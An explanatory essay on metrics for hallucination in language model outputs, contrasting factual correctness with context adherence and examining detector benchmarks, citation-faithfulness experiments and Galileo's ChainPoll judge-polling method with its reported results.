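# Measuring factual correctness and context adherence in language model outputs: what the scores capture and what they cannot

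## What is scored, and why without a right answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots, search assistants and customer-service tools run on such models, and their responses read just as smoothly when they are false as when they are true. Developers therefore score responses automatically, mostly for factual correctness or context adherence. A response is factually correct if what it says is true of the world, and it adheres to its context if the documents supplied with the question support everything in it. Galileo Technologies, a company with a platform for evaluating language model applications, offers a score for each property. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) describes the method behind both scores, which is to ask another language model several times whether a response contains an error and count the answers.

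### Answers from memory and answers from documents

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two rounds of training for the GPT models. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of Internet text, then learns from human feedback to produce outputs that raters prefer. What it retains about the world is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and not in a library it could search. People loosely call this its memory. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must name the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami, a plausible candidate, but the winner was Jon Fosse.

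Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the answer. Software searches a collection of documents for the passages that seem closest to the question and places them in the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Friel and Sanyal built a typical RAG system to test their scores, using questions about Covid-19 and a collection of 250,000 passages. They converted each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, the system retrieved the four best-matching passages, which are the context of the response, and gave them to the model along with the question.

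RAG reduces a model's dependence on memory but introduces other failures. The search may return irrelevant or incorrect passages, and the model may add information that no passage contains. Cherif (2026) points out in *HalluScan* that RAG's performance depends critically on the quality of the search and the document collection.

### Hallucination and its two forms

Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* distinguishes two kinds. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world that the model makes confidently and without reference to any particular input text, as in the Murakami answer. A closed-domain hallucination is information that the model makes up despite being told to use only a given context, such as a detail in an article's summary that the article itself doesn't contain.

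Friel and Sanyal adopted this division but defined both categories slightly more broadly. They count any false claim about the world as an open-domain hallucination, whether it is confident or hedged, and any departure from a reference text as a closed-domain hallucination, whether it contradicts the text or adds to it. Galileo uses its Correctness score to detect open-domain hallucinations and its Context Adherence score to detect closed-domain ones.

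The wider literature uses "hallucination" much more loosely. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one, and as models came to answer general questions, it spread to false statements of every kind. Even the most inclusive definition in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) refers to a source text, covering content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to it. Other researchers distinguish "factuality" from "faithfulness" hallucinations, or "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the input, from "extrinsic" ones, which go beyond it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) treats both pairs of terms as standard.

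Liu and colleagues show that two fields can judge the same answer differently. In their example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct.

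Researchers also disagree on whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, all but one thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The choice of definition affects error counts, because an abstention (a reply such as "I don't know") is a hallucination under some definitions and a good response under others.

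Human evaluators mostly check for closed-domain errors. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Comparison with the input text was by far the most common criterion, and only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. This is partly because nearly half of the evaluations concerned summarisation, where it is natural to check the output against the input.

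### Scoring with and without a reference answer

The oldest way to score a response is to compare it with a reference answer, a correct answer that someone wrote in advance. The strictest method, exact match, gives credit only if the two strings are identical. Word-overlap metrics are less strict. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a response shares with the reference, and ROUGE, from summarisation, measures overlap in several ways.

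One variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the response and the reference, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, precision (P) is L divided by the number of words in the response, recall (R) is L divided by the number of words in the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). Hallucination researchers often treat a response as wrong if the score is below 0.3.

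*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of hallucination detectors, gives two examples of how scoring by matching words can go wrong. In the first, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answers: "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of its twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.15, low enough for a good answer to be counted as a hallucination. In the second, the question is how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had. The reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". Half the words match, so the false answer scores 0.5 and is counted as correct.

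Such errors can add up to a large difference in measured accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* reports results for Mistral, a small open model, on a set of real Google queries. The model's accuracy was 7.8% when scored with ROUGE and 39.0% when GPT-4o mini compared the same responses with the reference answers and marked each one correct, incorrect or a refusal. In a check on 200 answers, human annotators agreed with 74% of the hallucination verdicts from GPT-4o mini and 40% of those from ROUGE. These answers were chosen because the two methods disagreed on them, so the gap in agreement is probably narrower on ordinary answers.

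Using a language model to compare meanings fixes much of what is wrong with counting words, but it still requires a reference answer, which many practical settings lack. Friel and Sanyal give two reasons. A company that monitors a live application cannot prepare right answers for whatever its users may type. Developers trying out new tasks can write a prompt in a minute, but a set of right answers takes far longer, particularly for creative tasks where nobody has yet settled what a right answer would look like.

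Both situations need a reference-free metric, one we can compute without knowing the right answer. The context of a RAG response is part of the input, is available for every question, and may not contain the answer, so it does not count as a reference answer here.

A reference-free metric has to find its evidence somewhere else, and most of them do so in one of three ways:

- **Asking a judge model.** A judge model is a language model that reads another model's response and rules on whether it contains a hallucination, which is how ChainPoll works.
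- **Checking claims.** Software splits the response into single checkable statements and tests each one against the context or against evidence from a search.
- **Comparing repeated answers.** The original model answers the same question several times, and disagreement between the answers counts as a sign of error.

### How researchers test a detector

A metric that needs no right answers in use still needs them when researchers want to know whether it works. They assemble a benchmark, a set of prompts and responses in which each response carries a label, hallucinated or clean. The metric gives every response a score, with higher numbers meaning more suspect, and the researchers compare scores with labels. (Galileo's own scores run the other way, so that a high Correctness is good; for testing, one simply reverses them.)

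To turn scores into decisions, someone must choose a threshold, and the detector flags every response that scores above it. A flagged response is a true positive if it is hallucinated and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is clean. The true positive rate is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean responses that it flags.

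Take six responses. Three are hallucinated, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three are clean, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Lowering the threshold catches the third hallucination but also produces a false alarm. The best setting depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are, which will differ between a medical application and a film recommender.

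It also depends on the base rate, the share of responses that contain a hallucination. While choosing their test data, Friel and Sanyal found that, by GPT-4's assessment, 20% of the summaries in SummEval, a popular benchmark with outputs from older models, contained a hallucination, compared with 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same documents. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, and reads 1,000 summaries from each source. Among the older summaries, it flags 160 hallucinated and 80 clean ones, so two flags in three are right. Among the ChatGPT summaries, the same detector flags 24 hallucinated and 97 clean ones, so four flags in five are false alarms, because there are fewer hallucinations to find. Base rates varied even more within Cherif's tests on small models, where they differed 37-fold between subject areas.

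Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers usually report one number that covers all thresholds. This number, the AUROC, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half.

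In the example there are nine such pairs. The hallucinated responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three clean ones, which makes six correctly ranked pairs. The one with 0.4 scores higher than the clean responses at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.6. The metric therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.89. A perfect metric has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. A metric below 0.5 ranks responses backwards. Cherif found that three of six methods gave higher hallucination scores to the correct responses of small models.

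An AUROC compares a detector's scores with labels, so it can be no more trustworthy than the labels. One detector in *The Illusion of Progress* uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words were according to the model's own probabilities. On Mistral's answers to the Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE supplied the labels, but 0.584, not far above guessing, when GPT-4o mini supplied them. The responses and scores were the same in both cases. Some researchers now avoid word matching when labeling responses. *DRIFT* (2026), a study of another detector, describes string matching as unreliable and instead uses GPT-4o to compare each response with the reference answer.

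The AUROC does not depend on the base rate. A detector with the two rates from the summarisation example would have the same AUROC on both sets of summaries, although most of its flags on one set are false. For this reason, *The Illusion of Progress* also reports the area under the precision-recall curve. That curve plots precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall, another name for the true positive rate. Its area changes with the base rate because precision does.

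The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divide all six scores in the example by ten, the hallucinated responses have scores of 0.09, 0.08 and 0.04, and the clean ones have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The hallucinated response still has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.89, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags nothing. Friel and Sanyal note in a footnote that larger values of their own metrics indicate a higher likelihood of hallucination, but that they do not assume the values are probabilities. Even a perfect AUROC does not show whether the scores are calibrated, for example whether 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are hallucinated.

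## Correctness and context adherence are different properties

Every test of a detector needs labels, and the people who write them have to know which property they are labelling. When a source is out of date, an answer that follows it exactly can be false, and one that contradicts it can be true.

### Two definitions

A response is factually correct if every claim in it is true at the time of the answer, whether or not the context contains the claim. Splunk, whose documentation now covers Galileo's scores, defines Correctness as a true-or-false verdict on this property.

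Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google (2021) give a careful definition of context adherence in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call their test Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In their example, P is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable to P, although P never mentions his age.

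The full definition adds three conditions. The statement must make sense on its own, so the rater uses the conversation to read the reply "he was 25 years old" as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". It must also be a declarative sentence, which excludes questions and commands. Finally, the reader interprets the statement at a fixed time, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true in some years and false in others.

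Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a procedure for human raters. The raters first read the output without its source and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the output. An output failed if any part was unsupported, if its wording was misleading, or if it changed a detail even slightly. Five people rated each example, and pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 92% of attribution judgements across the four datasets.

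The AIS test takes the source as given, involves no judgement about truth, and leaves the source's quality to other measures. In a RAG system, P is the retrieved context, and a response adheres to it if every claim in the response passes the test. Splunk's *Context Adherence* page similarly describes the ideal response, with a score at or near 1, as containing only information given in the context.

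### One outdated passage, four answers

Suppose a user asks how many member states the European Union has. The search step returns an undated page, written in 2019, that says "The EU grew to 28 member states when Croatia joined in 2013, and it has 28 today." The United Kingdom left in January 2020, so the right number is now 27. Here are four possible responses and the scores they should get.

| Response | Correctness | Context Adherence |
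|---|---|---|
| "The EU grew to 28 member states when Croatia joined in 2013." | True | 1 |
| "The EU has 27 member states." | True | 0 |
| "The EU has 28 member states." | False | 1 |
| "The EU has 30 member states." | False | 0 |

A developer can use the two scores together to locate the fault. If the model answers "28", it has followed its context, as a model in a RAG system should, and the developer needs to update the document collection. Splunk's advice for low Correctness scores includes telling the model to stick to its context, which would not help here because the model already did.

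Whether "27" is a good answer depends on the application. Most users would welcome it, but *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark for answers based on long documents, would count it as an error. Its rules forbid outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document. A company might want the same rule for an assistant that answers questions about its contracts.

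People also write answers that are true but unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues rated the human-written reference texts in their datasets. Among the news summaries that raters could understand, only 54% were fully attributable to the article. In one question-answering example, the reference answer correctly dates the musical *Carousel* to 1945, but the supplied passage is about Liverpool Football Club and doesn't give the year.

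Models that score well on one property can score poorly on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models separately on keeping to a document and on answering factual questions from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on documents with 69.9% but ninth on memory with 30.7%. OpenAI's o3 came fourteenth on documents with 36.2% but fourth on memory with 57.1%. Newer models have since replaced both. Because the two tests use different questions, the rankings are more informative than the gaps between the percentages.

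### Cases that strain the definitions

The EU example is easy because each response makes one plain claim. Real responses contain sums, advice and remarks about the documents, and evaluators have handled these cases differently.

If a source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a response can correctly give the total as 558, even though that number appears nowhere in the source. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because the rater has to add the figures and also know that these three films make up the trilogy. Their definition allows reasoning over the source, including arithmetic. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, a collection of 100,000 labelled RAG examples from Galileo, had GPT-4 decide which sentences the documents support, and their instructions allow numerical reasoning as a form of support. Jacovi and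 colleagues avoided the problem by excluding prompts that required mathematics. I think a correct sum should count as supported, because anyone who accepts the figures logically has to accept their total.

Annotation instructions differ more on common knowledge. Under the *RAGBench* instructions, a correctly stated well-known fact, such as a mathematical formula, is acceptable even if no document contains it. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to assume nothing beyond the text. Three of five raters rejected an answer about Ann Veneman because the passage called her only "she" and "Veneman". The *RAGBench* rule blurs correctness and context adherence, since a statement then counts as supported partly because it is true. It also departs from Splunk's definition, under which an adherent response contains only what the context gives. But nobody can apply the stricter rule completely. Even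 in the Harrison example, a reader has to know that musicians release albums to understand that "his album" means Harrison's.

Advice is often neither true nor false. "Speak to an immigration adviser" makes no claim, and AIS excludes commands. But "Apply before the June deadline" contains the claim that there is a deadline in June, which one can check against both the world and the context. Jacovi and colleagues therefore accept a response if each claim either has support or needs none. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, requires support only for legal propositions that are relevant to the query and not trivial.

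Passages can also conflict. Suppose the search had also returned a second page that gives the number of member states as 27. Each figure would then have a supporting passage, but a reader of both pages could no longer agree without qualification that "according to the context, the EU has 28 member states". A response that reports the disagreement would adhere to the whole context. In the fact-checking system of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a judge model that finds both supporting and refuting passages must return the verdict "conflicting evidence", and the program rejects "supported" or "refuted". The conflict doesn't affect factual correctness, because the right number is still 27.

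Facts that change over time make both properties harder to judge. "The EU has 28 member states" was true until the end of January 2020, so a label for factual correctness needs a date, and the labels in an old benchmark can become wrong. AIS specifies when a reader interprets the statement, but not when the source was written. If the page in the example included its date, a strict reader would accept "the EU had 28 member states in 2019" and reject "the EU has 28 member states". Whether the same answer adheres to its context can therefore depend on whether the search step kept the date.

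The last case is a response such as "the documents do not give the fee", which anyone can check by reading them. It should pass if the fee is missing, because the claim is then true and adds nothing from outside the documents, and fail if the fee is there. The *RAGBench* instructions treat a statement that the context lacks the answer as supported. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for judge models, leaves such statements out of the scoring unless the context directly contradicts them. The rubric in *Hallucination-Free?* marks stock refusals as "not applicable". The same reply can therefore raise a system's score, leave it unchanged or be excluded from the count, depending on the scoring rules.

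### A pilot with partly covered questions

Several of these cases occur together when the documents answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) presents a small evaluation of this situation, with five scenarios on UK immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. One question asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the applicant needs, and whether an average of 70% is enough.

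Each scenario comes with six versions of the reference material. Three cover one part of the question, two cover two parts, and one covers everything. That makes 30 cases, with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts. Mohammadi wrote the partial versions to encourage guessing. One states that migrants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same healthcare entitlement as the main visa holder, but it omits what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

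Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered each case five times with a plain prompt and five times with an added sentence telling them to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short. A judge model, again Claude Haiku 4.5, then assessed each part of each response. For a part the material covered, the main verdicts were a correct answer, an answer with an unsupported claim added, or an unnecessary failure to answer. For a part it did not cover, the verdict was that the model had either rightly withheld an answer or made an unsupported claim. An added claim counted as an error even if it was true, but advice counted only if it stated a fact. The evaluation treats the material as authoritative, so it measures context adherence, not factual correctness.

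With the plain prompt, Claude made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. The added sentence reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, although Llama then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Most of the remaining errors overstated the material. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Such an answer uses the right passage and number but fails the "according to" test because it drops a qualifier.

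Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a widely used tool whose faithfulness score is the share of a response's statements that the context supports. The test used 20 responses that Mohammadi had labelled by hand, 15 with at least one unsupported claim and five without. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1. Counting any score below 1 as a detected error therefore flags every response, and agrees with the hand labels only on the 15 that had unsupported claims. No threshold separated the two groups. The pilot's own judge agreed with the labels on 19 responses. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

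Mohammadi does not consider this a flaw in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context. In Mohammadi's view, the tool is unsuitable when the context is incomplete by design and withholding an answer is the right behaviour. This defence works for outside facts and most advice, because both go beyond the context. It is weaker for sums, which the "according to" test can accept, and for statements that information is missing, which a reader can verify from the context alone. Twenty responses are also too few to estimate how often RAGAS makes such judgements elsewhere.

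Mohammadi also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses by the same rules. The table gives the results for the plain prompt. A part counts as handled correctly if the responding model answered it from the material alone or rightly withheld an answer.

| Model that answered | Judge | Parts handled correctly | Covered parts with an added claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Haiku | 54% | 25% |
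| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet | 30% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Haiku | 44% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sonnet | 32% | 41% |

With Haiku as the judge, Claude beat Llama by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 19. With Sonnet as the judge, there was no clear difference between the models: Claude was 2 points behind, with an interval from 11 behind to 8 ahead. Haiku may have favoured its own answers. Mohammadi thinks it was mostly lenient, but we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

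The pilot is small. One person wrote the cases and the rubric and supplied all the hand labels, both judges come from the same company, and the interval for the original lead over Llama only just excluded zero. The pilot still gives reason to be cautious about relying on written definitions, because two judges with identical instructions disagreed widely about what the material supported.

### Support is not the same as use

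An older version of Galileo's *Context Adherence* page defined the score as measuring whether a response was "purely based on the context provided", and then explained that a high score means the context supports the response. These claims differ because "based on" describes how the model arrived at its answer, while "supports" describes how the context relates to the response.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. In the paper, a citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. (Many other researchers use "faithfulness" for support alone.) In one example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains this fact. The model may have taken the answer from the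 document, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then looked for a document to support it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The question, the documents and the response are identical in both cases.

A score computed only from the question, context and response cannot show whether the model used the context, because two models that give the same response get the same score even if only one of them used it. A better judge model would not help, because the text is identical in both cases. Checking whether the answer is factually correct would not help either. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic reasoning, points out that accuracy tests cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

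To learn whether a model used its context, researchers have to change the context and run the model again. Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give cited answers, and appended them to other documents. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no evidence, so a faithful model should not cite the altered document for the statement that the phrase came from. Command R+ did so in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the original answer had cited it for something else. These rates cover only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that inserting the phrase might change how the model produces its answer.

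Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, and compared each result with a run with nothing planted. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words drew the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets and in 3% on a web-based one. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, with rewards for right answers, did no better. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the model and the counting method also differ. Both experiments show that a citation can be poor evidence of where an answer came from, but they don't show that the answer came from memory, since the passage that supports it was still available.

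Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the answers more directly. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. The claim came from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. The four models that regularly cited sources attached citations to 89% to 100% of these claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

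The rates depend on the size of the change. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model may well follow a passage that seems plausible and use memory when the passage does not. The edited run is therefore evidence of what the model tends to rely on, but it does not show what the model did in the original run.

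Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the memory claims with entailment models, small models trained to recognise when one text implies another. These did no better than chance. The researchers suggest this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with that memory. But the edited passages no longer contained the original date, so a more careful checker could have found a contradiction. In ordinary use, the passage and the model's memory often agree, and then there is no contradiction to find. The best of the ten detection methods they compared looks at how the model's probabilities for the disputed word change when the context is removed. Its average AUROC was 0.79, and they concluded that even this method measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

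The difference between correctness and context adherence may not matter to someone who wants one right answer with a source that confirms it. It matters more to an organisation whose documents change, because a model that answers from memory will look adherent until someone updates a document, and may then keep giving the old answer.

### What neither property covers

A response can be true and fully supported but still be a bad answer. In the EU example, the sentence about Croatia gets full marks on both scores, but it doesn't give the current number of member states.

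Neither score measures completeness. Splunk compares adherence to precision and completeness to recall, and scores them separately. *RAGBench* defines completeness as the fraction of the context sentences relevant to the question that the response used. Suppose four of a context's ten sentences are relevant, and the response uses three sentences, two of them relevant. Completeness is 2/4, or 0.5, even if the context supports every word of the response. GPT-4 chose the "used" sentences by reading the finished response, so the formula does not measure whether a sentence influenced what the model wrote.

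Relevance is also separate from context adherence. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to ignore it, and the raters accepted a well-supported list of bands as an answer to a question about when the British Invasion in music took place. A model can therefore score well by being evasive. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it can reply that the company "faced challenges", which the financial report will support. To prevent this, Jacovi and colleagues use judge models to disqualify responses that don't address the request, and count them as inaccurate.

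Finally, neither score assesses the retrieved documents. Splunk's *Context Relevance* score measures how well they match the query, but the outdated EU page would probably score well because it covers the right subject. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, note that a grounded answer can rest on a source that is stale or that the user had no right to see. Their software checks for both problems by comparing the retrieved documents with a versioned record of the collection that includes when each document was current and who may read it.

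## Asking a judge model several times: ChainPoll

Galileo computes Correctness and Context Adherence with the same method. Friel and Sanyal call it ChainPoll because the judge model writes out a chain of reasoning before each answer and the software then polls the answers.

### The procedure

In the 2023 version, the judge was gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that most people then knew as ChatGPT. The calculation has three steps:

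1. Ask the judge whether the response contains a hallucination, with a prompt that makes it reason step by step before it answers yes or no.
2. Collect several answers to this prompt, typically five.
3. Divide the number of "yes" answers by the total.

If four of the five answers are "yes", the score is 0.8. Five answers allow only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The answers can differ because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different argument.

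The judge writes its reasoning before its verdict because a model generates text in order, so the verdict can draw only on what precedes it. Friel and Sanyal refined the wording of their prompt, which they call "detailed CoT" (for chain of thought), until it reliably produced a systematic explanation. In their example, a response about Covid-19 research describes a study of severe influenza cases over five seasons. The judge restates this claim, goes through the four retrieved documents, finds no such study, and concludes that the documents do not support the response.

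Galileo shows users one of these explanations, always one that supports the majority verdict. Friel and Sanyal acknowledge that researchers have questioned whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its verdict, but they say a sound argument is useful to the reader either way. That is fair when the verdict is right, but the judge also produces an argument for a wrong verdict, so users have to check the argument themselves.

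Asking a judge model for three answers in one request costs less than sending three requests, because OpenAI charges for the prompt only once, as Galileo explains. Several answers from gpt-3.5-turbo also cost much less than one from GPT-4, which Friel and Sanyal considered a very good judge but too expensive for routine use.

Both scores are the fraction of "yes" votes, but "yes" means hallucinated in the paper and factual or supported in the product. A response judged hallucinated in four of five votes therefore scores 0.8 in the paper and 0.2 in the product.

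### What repetition can and cannot correct

Galileo argues that repetition works because every valid argument leads to the right answer, while an invalid one can lead to any answer. The idea comes from self-consistency, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most common answer is used. This suits arithmetic, where wrong answers are spread over many numbers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error gives the same answer.

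Polling a judge model several times can average out occasional mistakes, but it makes a consistent mistake look more certain. Suppose each vote has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority of five votes is then right 84% of the time. If each vote has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority is right 16% of the time.

Consistent mistakes are a particular problem for Correctness. The Correctness and Adherence versions of ChainPoll differ only in the prompt. For Adherence, the prompt includes the retrieved documents, and the judge checks whether they support the response. For Correctness, the judge checks whether the response is true but is given no evidence, so it must rely on what it retained from training. If it makes the same error about the 2023 Nobel Prize as the model that named Murakami, it can vote "factual" all five times.

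*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, includes a judge under the same restriction, called a "blind judge". The judge's prompt lists signs to look for, including contradictions of widely known facts, suspiciously specific names and dates, false confidence, and inconsistencies within the answer. Only the first requires knowledge of the subject. The others can help with an unfamiliar topic, but relying on them could lead the judge to reject a true answer that contains an exact date or accept a false one that is vague and consistent.

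In the 2023 tests, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote most of the responses and also judged them, so the judge often had the same knowledge gaps as the model that answered. A different judge model would reduce this overlap, though models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions. For critical applications, Galileo recommends also checking facts against trusted databases.

### Verdicts instead of grades

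The earlier method most similar to ChainPoll is G-Eval, which asks a judge model to grade a response from 1 to 5 according to written guidelines. The score is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. If the probabilities are 10% for a 3, 60% for a 4 and 30% for a 5, the score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. When the judge's probabilities are not available, G-Eval collects 20 grades and averages them.

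Friel and Sanyal attribute ChainPoll's better results partly to having the judge give its reasoning before its verdict. The original G-Eval prompts either did not ask for reasoning or asked for it after the grade, when it could no longer affect the result. In early experiments, Friel and Sanyal also found that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than grades, even when the judge answered only once, but they give no figures for this.

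Galileo later argued for yes-or-no verdicts on the grounds that, if the instructions don't define the difference between a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale, a judge has no clear basis for choosing between them, and its grades may vary widely when the same input is repeated. But this supports better grading instructions as much as it supports verdicts. Galileo tried both verdicts and grades for Completeness, its score for how much of the relevant context a response covers, and chose grades because they gave more useful results. Completeness is a matter of degree, whereas a single unsupported claim is enough to make a response fail on adherence.

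Later work also suggests that reasoning before scoring doesn't always help. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that when the score was an average weighted by the model's probabilities, as in G-Eval, judges did better without chain-of-thought prompts in 30 of 40 comparisons. This may be because a model that has just written an argument for a verdict gives that verdict a probability close to 1, which leaves little to average. ChainPoll avoids this by generating several separate arguments, so its results may still benefit from reasoning.

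### Why Friel and Sanyal built a new test

Before testing ChainPoll, Friel and Sanyal reviewed 15 datasets and rejected most of them. Their main complaint was that a detector could do well on popular benchmarks without being able to find the errors that newer models make.

SummEval contains summaries from 24 models, all weaker than the models of 2023. Human annotators rated how consistent each summary was with its article, and many of the low ratings went to a few models that produced near-gibberish. One of their summaries includes "the is the of the new japan pro wrestling organization". A detector can spot such text without comparing it with the article.

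Friel and Sanyal demonstrated this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. On SummEval, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.458 with the human ratings, slightly above ChainPoll's 0.427. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) GPTScore, a published metric that adds an instruction before the text and then computes perplexity, reached 0.460, so the instruction added almost nothing. On Friel and Sanyal's new test, GPTScore did little better than guessing. Fluent models word their errors as smoothly as the rest of their text, so improbable wording is no longer a sign of error.

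HaluEval has a different flaw. Most of its hallucinated examples came from telling ChatGPT to hallucinate, and in the question-answering part the invented answers were much longer than the clean ones, averaging 66 characters against 14. A program that used length alone, flagging every answer of 25 characters or more, would catch about 95% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag about 10% of the clean answers.

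The replacement, RealHall, consists of four datasets that Friel and Sanyal chose to be difficult, realistic and varied. Two of them test for open-domain hallucinations:

- **Open Assistant** contains opening requests that people wrote for a chatbot, on many subjects.
- **TriviaQA** contains general-knowledge questions by trivia enthusiasts, which the model had to answer without documents.

The other two test for closed-domain hallucinations:

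- **COVID-QA** is the set of Covid-19 questions with four retrieved passages each.
- **DROP** asks questions that require several facts from a passage, for example finding two numbers and subtracting one from the other.

### The results

The table shows the AUROC on each dataset. SelfCheck-BertScore, which compares a response with 20 more answers from the same model, was the best of the rival methods. The "simpler prompt" column shows results for ChainPoll with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning instead of the detailed one.

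| Dataset | ChainPoll | ChainPoll, simpler prompt | SelfCheck-BertScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 0.697 | 0.629 | 0.555 | 0.533 |
| TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.615 |
| COVID-QA | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.686 | 0.650 |
| DROP | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.665 | 0.517 |
| Average | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.579 |

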